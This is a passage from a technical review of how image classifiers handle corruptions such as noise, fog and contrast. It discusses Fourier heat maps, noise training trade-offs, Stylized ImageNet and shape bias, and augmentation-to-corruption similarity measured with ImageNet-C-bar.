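Here $k$ and $l$ count how often the pattern repeats from top to bottom and from left to right, and the result is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. Researchers usually plot the magnitudes as a square with the lowest frequencies in the centre. In photographs, most of the energy (the sum of the squared magnitudes) lies near the centre, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies around the centre and deletes the rest, which leaves broad patches of colour. A high-pass filter deletes the lowest frequencies and leaves fine detail.

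### The spectrum of a corruption

To find out which frequencies a corruption $C$ affects, Yin and colleagues subtract the original picture from the corrupted one, transform the difference, and average the magnitudes over many pictures:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)[k,l]|\,\big].$$

They did this for CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise changes all frequencies about equally, so relative to a photograph it is strong at high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes have most of their energy at low frequencies. Many kinds of blur count as high-frequency corruptions because they remove fine detail. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) instead uses Gaussian blur as its low-frequency corruption, presumably because a blurred picture retains low frequencies.

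One number summarises each spectrum, the share of the change that lies at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter $H$ keeps a 27 by 27 block of the 32 by 32 frequencies. Noise with equal energy at every frequency would have $27^2/32^2$, or 71%, of its energy in that block.

The label "low-frequency" can mislead in the case of contrast. A program that keeps a fraction $q$ of the contrast changes the picture by

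$$C(X)-X=-(1-q)\,(X-\bar{X}),$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the picture's average colour. The difference is a faint negative of the photograph itself, and its spectrum is low-frequency only because photographs are. The program weakens fine detail and broad shading in the same proportion. Fog of the ImageNet-C kind also fades the whole photograph while it adds the cloud. The spectrum of a corruption therefore indicates where the change is largest in absolute terms, which need not be where the classifier loses its cues.

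### Fourier heat maps

The same striped patterns can serve as test corruptions. Yin and colleagues add one pattern at a time to a picture:

$$\tilde{X}_{k,l}=X+r\,v\,U_{k,l}.$$

Here $U_{k,l}$ is a single pattern scaled to length 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. They made a Fourier heat map by plotting the error rate for each pattern at its place in the square of frequencies. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 test pictures and $v=4$, which changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white. On ImageNet they used all the validation pictures and $v=15.7$, or about 7% of the range.

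Networks with ordinary training made many errors on both datasets at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial perturbations, had a similar effect. A separate test that used random noise instead of regular stripes gave similar results. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but the other two made far fewer errors when it contained only high frequencies.

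Information loss probably doesn't explain these errors. At $v=24$, some single patterns reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although Yin and colleagues judged that the images kept their content. People can easily ignore a regular set of stripes.

However, a heat map does not show which frequencies a network uses to recognise objects. Strong, perfectly regular stripes are unlike anything in the training pictures, so they may disturb a network even at frequencies it hardly needs. One network's map also does not describe networks in general. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity from the effect of very small pixel changes on a network's output. They found that vision networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

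Which frequencies count as high also depends on image size. The finest stripes a CIFAR-10 image can hold repeat 16 times across it, but stripes that repeat 16 times across a full-sized ImageNet image are fairly broad. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still uses CIFAR-10 heat maps to help explain better results on corrupted ImageNet images, and leaves the check at the larger size to future work.

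### Cues at both ends of the spectrum

Yin and colleagues also trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures with the same heavy filtering. Accuracy still exceeded 30% when only low frequencies were left and the pictures looked like simple globs of colour. It reached about 50% when only high frequencies were left, although those pictures looked almost blank to people.

Photographs therefore contain a great deal of class information that people would hardly notice, some of which a little noise or blur would destroy.

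But the experiment is better evidence about the pictures than about ordinary networks. Its networks were trained only on filtered pictures, so they had to use whatever the filter left. A network trained on complete photographs may depend on the same cues heavily or not at all. The high-frequency cues may also be meaningful. Yin and colleagues had to increase the contrast to make them visible in print, but such faint detail can include the object's outline.

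To measure which frequencies an ordinary network relies on, researchers have to train it as usual and filter only the test pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), do this at several cutoffs and average the accuracies. But a low score may mean that the network makes little use of the remaining frequencies, or that the filtered pictures are so unlike its training pictures that it can't apply cues it has learned.

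High scores are easier to interpret, and some ordinary networks achieve them with very few of an image's frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for an ImageNet network to recognise a class. They tested convolutional networks and transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. Their search divides the spectrum into large blocks, tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and keeps the ones that make the network's answers fit the class best. It then repeats the process inside those selections with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain, since $0.6^6\approx0.047$.

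For some classes that 5% was enough. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. But the 94% covers only pictures of window screens. If the filter makes any photograph look like a mesh, the network might also label a filtered picture of a dog as a window screen.

Classes with such frequency shortcuts generally had higher accuracy than other classes on both ImageNet-C and clean pictures, but lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared networks. CCT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, was the most prone to shortcuts of the four networks tested. It classified 57.7% of the ImageNet-C pictures correctly, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 that was almost equally accurate on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues explain that most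 of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which the corruptions largely preserve but drawings do not.

A network can do comparatively well on ImageNet-C with cues that fail on drawings, so a good score does not rule out semantic fragility.

### Noise training against fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues were the first to report that training with Gaussian noise improves accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur but lowers it on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues then compared four ways of training on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment, in the last column, trains on a varied mixture of altered images.

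| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| JPEG | 80 | 91 | 85 | 81 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

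Noise training raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on shot noise, but lowered it from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on contrast. The overall average rose by six points, so the average alone doesn't show that errors on fog nearly tripled.

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by frequency. Noise swamps a photograph's high frequencies (its fine detail), where the photograph has little energy, but hardly affects its low frequencies (its broad shading). A network trained on noisy pictures therefore performs best when it ignores the high frequencies and uses the low ones. Fog disturbs the low frequencies that such a network relies on.

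A low-pass filter can make a network rely on low frequencies without noise training. A network trained and tested behind such a filter became more accurate on noise and blur (accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 74%) and less accurate on fog (from 90% to 82%) and contrast (from 82% to 69%). Noise training has a similar effect, which is good evidence that a preference for low frequencies contributes to the trade-off, but that preference doesn't explain all of it. Noise training also lowered accuracy on motion blur, even though motion blur mostly affects fine detail.

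The appendix to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* shows the same trade-off on ImageNet, with corruptions applied in memory. Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast. High-pass filtering had the reverse effect, raising accuracy to 65% on fog and 49% on contrast but lowering it under every other corruption. The paper's main text reports that high-pass filtering made results worse on all corruptions, which is true only for CIFAR-10-C. By the paper's definition, the ImageNet filter removed only the average brightness and patterns of exactly horizontal or vertical bands. Removing so little and retraining improved accuracy on fog, so the foggy pictures still held class information that the ordinary network had missed.

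Ford and colleagues' results by severity support the same conclusion for noise-trained networks. Noise training lowered accuracy by only 3 points in the mildest CIFAR-10-C fog, but from 77% to 38% in the densest fog and from 86% to 19% at the lowest contrast. A network of the same design without noise training could recognise most of these pictures, so information loss can't explain why noise training lowered accuracy so much.

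It is uncertain how much noise training lowers average accuracy on the contrast corruption. Ford and colleagues report 92% for their ordinary network and 59% for their noise-trained one, a loss of 33 points. Yin and colleagues, using the same architecture, report 82% and 57%, a loss of 25 points. The studies differ mainly in the ordinary network's score.

Frequency explains the contrast result less well than the fog result, because lowering the contrast weakens all frequencies alike. A noise-trained network may instead have learned to ignore faint variations as probable noise, including an object's edges when low contrast makes them just as faint. This would be a simple mismatch in image statistics and would fit the steep fall in accuracy as severity increases, but neither study tested it.

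On ImageNet, the trade-off almost vanished when Ford and colleagues used the released JPEG files instead of pictures corrupted in memory. In the densest fog, the ordinary network was 51% accurate on the in-memory pictures and the noise-trained network was 40% accurate. On the released files, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 43%, while the noise-trained network's stayed at 40%. This is what one would expect if the ordinary network had been using fine detail to classify foggy images and JPEG compression had removed some of that detail.

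### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If fog causes errors because of the frequencies it disturbs, training on noise that disturbs the same frequencies should help. Yin and colleagues measured fog's typical magnitude $\sigma_{k,l}$ at each frequency and constructed "fog noise" with the same average spectrum:

$$\sum_{k,l}\varepsilon_{k,l}\,U_{k,l},\qquad \varepsilon_{k,l}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{k,l}^2).$$

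The researchers built noise from striped patterns, giving each a random strength typical of fog at that pattern's frequency. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise and tested it on the benchmark's fog. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

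The training made the network less accurate on fog at every severity. In the densest fog, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, more than doubling its error rate. Yet the network's heat map showed greater tolerance of low-frequency patterns, which was the aim of the training. Fog's average spectrum therefore does not explain why classifiers fail on fog, and a heat map does not reliably predict a network's accuracy on it.

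This seriously weakens the frequency account, because fog is one of the corruptions it was meant to explain. The account can still help explain why training on ordinary noise hurts performance on fog, but it can't show what a network would need to learn to do well on fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that low-frequency corruptions are harder to train against because natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies. A network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but it loses more by ignoring low ones. Their filtering experiment supports this, since accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. The hypothesis may explain why fog-noise training fails to help. It is less clear why the training did so much harm, especially since the network became more tolerant of the low-frequency patterns in the heat map.

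Differences between fog and fog noise that the average spectrum leaves out may be part of the answer. Fog fades the photograph, whereas fog noise leaves it at full strength and darkens a region as often as it brightens it. The strengths of fog noise's patterns are also independent of one another, so it may lack structure that a fog cloud gets from how its patterns line up. Fading could be particularly harmful if training on fog noise makes a network rely less on broad shading and more on fine detail. The network would then do worse than before on a corruption that also weakens fine detail.

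Another result counts somewhat against fading as the main cause. For each CIFAR-10 corruption, Yin and colleagues trained a network on all the others they could apply and tested it on the one left out. The network tested on fog had trained on reduced contrast, among other corruptions, but its accuracy was 91%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network, so training on faded pictures helped little. There was little room for improvement, though, because the ordinary network scored only 96% on clean pictures.

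The fog-noise experiment rules out one statistic as the cause of fog failures, but it does not rule out a statistics mismatch in general, since fading, brightening and the structure of a cloud are also low-level properties of a picture. It also provides no evidence that the network lacks a grasp of the class.

### AutoAugment and the trade-off

The AutoAugment column in the table shows that a network can improve on noise without losing accuracy on fog. AutoAugment is a set of picture alterations that an automatic search selected for high accuracy on clean pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast steps because the benchmark includes those changes. The resulting network improved on every CIFAR-10-C corruption except pixelation. Its average accuracy was 86%, and its mCE was 64, with the ordinary network rather than AlexNet set to 100. Gaussian noise training had an mCE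 of 98, despite its large gains on noise.

Results on ImageNet were similar. AutoAugment raised average accuracy over twelve corruptions from 51% to 59%, with gains on fog (57% to 65%), contrast (44% to 57%) and Gaussian noise (45% to 58%). Accuracy fell only on zoom blur, by about 3 points.

The trade-off therefore comes from training on one narrow kind of change, not from a general limit of convolutional networks. The gains on fog and contrast may still be partly due to similar changes in training, since one of AutoAugment's operations evens out a picture's brightness levels, which also alters contrast. Yin and colleagues also point out that the AutoAugment network did worse than the ordinary one at some frequencies, so new kinds of corruption might expose weaknesses that the benchmark does not test.

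### Transformers and multimodal models

Later work on transformers has so far reproduced the gains from noise training but not the losses on fog and contrast. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 100 ImageNet classes using DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures. In one version they added Gaussian noise to a random square patch of each training picture. They then trained a simple classifier on the transformer's features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

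| Test pictures | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with noise patches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Shot noise | 21.3 | 45.7 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| Contrast | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2 | 35.4 |
| Snow | 30.2 | 28.8 |

Accuracy under noise more than doubled, and accuracy on fog and contrast rose slightly instead of falling. These results do not yet show that transformers escape the trade-off, because the noise covered only a patch of each training picture and fine detail remained useful in the rest. Yin and colleagues had added noise to every pixel, and their training method and dataset were also different. A fair comparison would require training a transformer on noise across the whole picture.

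Zhang and colleagues also found a small trade-off in the other direction. They trained a transformer on half-resolution images for the first three quarters of training and on full-resolution images for the rest. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on contrast and from 47.1% to 48.2% on fog, but fell from 32.1% to 29.6% under Gaussian noise. The paper describes this result as a high-frequency bias in the text but as a low-frequency bias in a table caption, so the accuracies are more reliable than the label.

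Combining the two techniques improved results on noise, fog and contrast alike. This advantage disappeared with a larger transformer and all thousand ImageNet classes. The combined method then had an error of 56.7% on ImageNet-C, against 56.5% for standard DINOv2, but it used less than half the computation.

Adversarial attacks give another sign that transformers and convolutional networks respond to different frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that adversarial perturbations work mainly through low and middle frequencies in transformers, and through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks. The result may not apply to corruptions such as fog or noise.

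*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured each vision-language model's sensitivity to patterns of different frequencies, then added noise of equal strength to one frequency band at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands to which the model was most sensitive, which is consistent with the general idea behind Yin and colleagues' account. The fog-noise result is a reason not to extend that idea to weather corruptions without testing it.

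In models that take both text and images, the preferred frequencies may not be fixed. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) derives a frequency profile from the attention weights between a model's text input and different parts of the picture, and finds that the profile changes with the wording of the prompt. If so, the same model could tolerate a corruption when answering one question about a picture and fail when answering another.

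## Experiments that change the training images

If training on noisy pictures gives a network a better grasp of what a dog looks like, the network should also get better at recognizing dogs in fog, frost or blur. If the training only teaches it to tolerate noise, it should improve only on noise and similar corruptions. Early experiments, mostly with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, seemed to contradict each other.

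### Networks trained on one distortion

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, sorted into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. They trained each of nine networks on only one version of the images. One version had uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and another had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

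These specialised networks beat human observers by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on, wherever human results were available. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough evidence to identify the object, and networks of this design could use it.

Training a network on one distortion helped only slightly with a few others and lowered its accuracy on some. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance level on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. A network trained on uniform noise was also close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

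Training on more kinds of images did not prepare networks for a kind of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of images each, leaving out only uniform noise for one and only salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on the kinds they had trained on, but got just 11 to 14% right on the noise left out. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained specifically on that noise got more than 70%.

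The difference between the two kinds of noise may explain this. Before adding either one, the program turned the picture grey and reduced its contrast to 30%, so brightness ranged only from 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Black and white specks stand out clearly from such a picture and leave the pixels between them unchanged, so a network could learn to ignore the specks and rely on the rest. Uniform noise shifts every pixel, which leaves no intact pixels to rely on. The 2018 experiments didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the network had learned to undo one kind of damage without learning anything more general about dogs or chairs.

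### Tuned noise training

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results from noise training in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. They tuned the strength of the noise and found that a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than the noise at severity 5 in ImageNet-C.

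Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's fifteen corruptions, so they also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas and is not one of the fifteen. The table gives accuracy in percent on the released ImageNet-C files, averaged over the five severities. The last two columns are for training methods discussed below.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | Gaussian noise | Stylized ImageNet | AugMix |
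|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 58 | 41 | 41 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 | 37 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 | 43 | 48 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 32 | 38 | 32 | 35 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 | 41 | 40 |
| Frost | 38 | 41 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 | 43 | 51 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| JPEG | 53 | 58 | 62 | 58 | 60 |
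| All 12 except noise | 42 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 50 |

Training with speckle noise doubled accuracy on impulse noise, from 24% to 49%. Impulse noise is nearly the same as salt-and-pepper noise, so this is the kind of transfer the 2018 networks failed to show. Training with Gaussian noise also raised average accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions by almost 5 percentage points.

That 5-point gain varied by corruption. Accuracy rose by 9 to 11 points on pixelation, JPEG compression and glass blur, which all disturb fine detail. It rose by 6 points on frost, stayed the same on contrast and fell slightly on fog, a milder form of the trade-off between noise and fog in earlier experiments. The foggy pictures contained enough evidence for accuracy above 44%, since a network trained on both Gaussian noise and stylized pictures got 57% of them right. If the network had gained a firmer grasp of the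 categories, its accuracy should have improved in fog as well as in frost.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, trained to produce whatever noise most disrupted the classifier's predictions. Accuracy on snow rose from 33% to 36% when this noise was independent from pixel to pixel, and to 39% when the second network could produce clumps up to three pixels wide. They attribute the extra gain to the clumps' resemblance to snow.

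Ordinary adversarial training again reduced accuracy on foggy images. In one comparison, a ResNet-152 with this training and an added denoising layer classified only 4.6% of them correctly, compared with 49.1% for a standard ResNet-152.

### Why the noise results differ

Rusak and colleagues point to the "vastly higher" noise levels in the 2018 experiments. A rough calculation supports this only in part. Uniform noise between $-w$ and $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$, and dividing by 0.3 allows for the reduced contrast of the pictures. The strongest setting, $w=0.9$, is then equivalent to

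$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{3}\times 0.3}\approx 1.7$$

on a picture with full contrast, compared with 0.38 for Gaussian noise at severity 5. (Cutting off values outside the range from black to white weakens both somewhat.) But the setting $w=0.2$ comes out at about 0.38, and only three of the eight settings were stronger than that.

The training procedure also differed. The 2018 specialist networks learned the categories from distorted pictures, with hardly any clean ones and a fifth of the data. The 2020 networks had already been trained on the categories, and their further training still included clean pictures. When Rusak and colleagues trained a network on noise from scratch, it did worse than an already trained network that they trained further on noise. Ford and colleagues had also trained from scratch, adding noise of random strength to every picture, and had found weaker gains.

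No experiment removed these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The two studies are still compatible, because transfer from one noise to another is possible when the noise is moderate and the network has learned the categories from clean pictures, but not automatic. The 2020 gains were also far larger on noise (about 30 points) than on anything else.

### Texture bias and Stylized ImageNet

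Noise training aims to make a network tolerate a change in the picture. A more ambitious aim is to change the cues the network uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first measured which cues networks used. They made 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. A ResNet-50 classified one of these, with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, as an Indian elephant.

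Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

On pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 96% of the answers that matched either cue. The figure was 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because a substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

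Networks shown repainted pictures often name the category that the texture came from. This is better evidence that they rely on a misleading cue than a fall in accuracy would be, because a mismatch in image statistics could explain why they err but not why they so often choose that category.

To test whether training could change the bias toward texture, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet by rendering every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting randomly chosen from a collection of 79,434. In the new images, an object's texture no longer indicates its category, but its overall shape is mostly intact.

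They checked this with networks that process only small patches of a picture and so can't relate distant parts of an object. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the true label among its five highest-scoring answers (top-5 accuracy) for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. The same design reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet. Small patches of pattern are thus nearly enough to classify ordinary ImageNet images, so training on them does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

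A standard ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. The table compares how well networks trained on each kind of image classified the other kind.

| Training pictures | Top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy on Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The network trained on repainted pictures also worked well on photographs, but the network trained on ordinary photographs did poorly on repainted pictures. The repainted pictures clearly contained usable evidence, most of which the photograph-trained network did not use. Repainting also changes colours, contrast and fine detail, so part of that network's failure may come from unfamiliar image statistics.

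The network trained on repainted pictures also did better than the ordinary one on noise, reduced contrast, high-pass filtering and almost every other distortion in a further test, although it had trained on none of them. The exception was blur. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-C, a network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures got 45% right overall, against 39% for the ordinary network. Accuracy improved by 8 points on snow and 1 point on fog.

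Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the greater shape bias. But the paintings both made texture useless as a cue and exposed the network to a huge variety of colours and patterns.

### Separating shape bias from variety

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape from the effect of varied style by training networks on edge maps, which are white outlines on a black background. Edge maps keep an object's shape and remove its texture, but add no variety of style. The networks were small ResNet-18s that classified images into 20 ImageNet categories. Each network trained first on edge maps or stylized pictures, then on a mixture of those and ordinary photographs.

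The table shows two tests of shape bias. The first counts answers that match the shape in 400 pictures with conflicting cues. The second measures accuracy on photographs cut into a 4 by 4 grid with the pieces shuffled. Shuffling destroys the overall shape, so lower accuracy indicates greater reliance on shape.

| Training | Shape answers out of 400 | Accuracy on shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 63 | 67% |
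| Stylized pictures | 144 | 38% |
| Edge maps | 155 | 34% |

By both measures, training on edge maps produced slightly more shape bias than training on stylized pictures. But only the stylized pictures considerably improved robustness to corruptions such as Gaussian blur, while edge maps did not help consistently.

Applying styles to the edge maps produced the strongest shape bias. To get the greatest robustness, though, Mummadi and colleagues had to blend the original photograph and its textures back in, which greatly reduced the shape bias. They concluded that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is only a by-product.

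The experiment shows that raising shape bias is not enough to make a network robust to corruption. It is weaker evidence that shape is useless under corruption, because edge maps look so different from photographs that a network can learn to use outlines for edge maps and textures for photographs. Mummadi and colleagues noticed that networks started using texture again once photographs were added to the training. To counter this, they randomly varied the mean and spread of each feature while the network trained on photographs. This raised the number of shape answers from 155 to 193 for the network trained on edge maps.

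They also took a network trained on photographs and used stylized or corrupted pictures to retrain only the numbers that scale and shift its features after normalization. This raised shape bias or robustness considerably. They infer that ordinary training produces features for shape and features that survive corruption, but gives them little weight. If so, the network is fragile more because of how it combines features than because it lacks suitable ones.

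Results from other networks have also weakened the case that shape bias explains robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites Gavrikov and Keuper's large-scale comparison of ImageNet networks as showing that several explanations based on such biases do not hold.

### Measuring how closely training resembles the test

A gain credited to varied training alterations may instead come from some of them resembling the test corruptions. The usual safeguard is to leave the test corruptions out of the training, as the designers of ImageNet-C asked. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed with a small experiment on CIFAR-10 that this safeguard is weak. They trained networks on blends of shifted copies of a picture and tested them on motion blur. The training contained no blur,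 but overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur, and the networks did much better than an ordinary network. Training on altered colours gave no such gain.

To measure resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of a network with ordinary training. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of feature values that this layer computes for picture $x$. An alteration $t$ then has the average effect

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

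Two alterations are similar if they push the features in the same direction by the same amount. For a training method that draws alterations at random, Mintun and colleagues took a large sample $A$ and measured how close its nearest member comes to the average effect of the corruption $c$:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The minimal sample distance measures how close a method's nearest alteration comes to a corruption. If a method draws 100,000 alterations and only a handful look like blur, its distance to blur is still small, even though the typical alteration looks nothing like blur. This measure fits how networks learn. In a test that used a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur as training alterations, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy pictures was nearly zero.

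Mintun and colleagues then combined nine simple operations in all 512 possible ways, trained a network on each combination and compared distance with error on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they put the combinations in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated, exceeded 0.6 for twelve of the fifteen corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur, 0.68 for fog and 0.66 for frost, but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

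This kind of correlation could mislead, because a method with more operations will usually produce some alteration closer to a given corruption, and may also train a better network for unrelated reasons. Two checks make that explanation less likely. Adding solarization, which inverts bright tones, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks only on selected alterations from the AugMix method, about 100 of those closest to the test corruptions were enough to beat the full method by roughly a point. Results were about 5 points worse with the least similar ones.

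The measure worked less well for fog, where AutoAugment's distance from the corruption did not predict its error. The match in frequencies had also failed to predict the effect of training on fog noise.

### Ten unfamiliar corruptions

These results suggest that a method could score well on ImageNet-C because its training images resemble the benchmark's. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (usually written with a bar over the C). They adapted 30 corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, keeping each mild enough for people to make out the picture. They then looked for sets of ten that were about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network but as far from it as possible in the feature space. They fixed this procedure before seeing how any special training method performed.

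The final ten include clouds of plasma, brown and Perlin noise, a checkerboard that covers parts of the picture, concentric waves, stripes of a single frequency, bright sparkles, and distortion like that seen through rippling water. None is modelled on fog or frost.

Mintun and colleagues tested seven ways of training a ResNet-50. AugMix, by Hendrycks, Mu and others, puts copies of a picture through short chains of operations, such as rotating, shifting and reducing the number of tones, and blends the results. It also trains the network to give similar answers for different versions of the same picture. DeepAugment distorts the picture as it passes through another neural network, which produces changes that are hard to describe as a simple filter. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of each picture. Adversarial noise is Rusak and colleagues' method that allows small clumps of noise.

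The table shows the error in percent on both benchmarks, with all corruptions applied in memory. The last column compares each method's improvement on the new benchmark with its improvement on the old one, both measured against ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
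| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept 13%. Methods with a broader range of alterations generally kept more, though Stylized ImageNet kept only a third despite using thousands of paintings. The figures for adversarial noise and DeepAugment come from networks released by those methods' developers, who used somewhat different training settings.

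ImageNet-C-bar is not simply harder than ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from training on altered images, and these networks' errors did not rise consistently on the new benchmark. A small vision transformer's error, for example, fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar.

The average improvements still overstate how broadly the best methods helped. For DeepAugment combined with AugMix, about 85% of the improvement on the new benchmark comes from three of the ten corruptions: blue-noise specks, stripes of a single frequency and concentric waves. Error on the specks fell from 68.6% to 34.9%. Blue-noise specks are conceptually similar to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure wrongly placed the two far apart. On the other seven corruptions, error fell by an average of only 2 percentage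 points. Some of these were mild, with errors around 35%, so there was little room to improve. But error under plasma noise was still 67.9%, compared with 71.7% for ordinary training, and on one of the two sparkle corruptions (the paper's tables disagree about which) every method's error stayed above 74%.

Without the blue-noise specks and the checkerboard, AutoAugment (57.3%) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) would have been almost level with ordinary training (57.4%). Whether a method appears to make networks robust in general can therefore depend on which corruptions are chosen.

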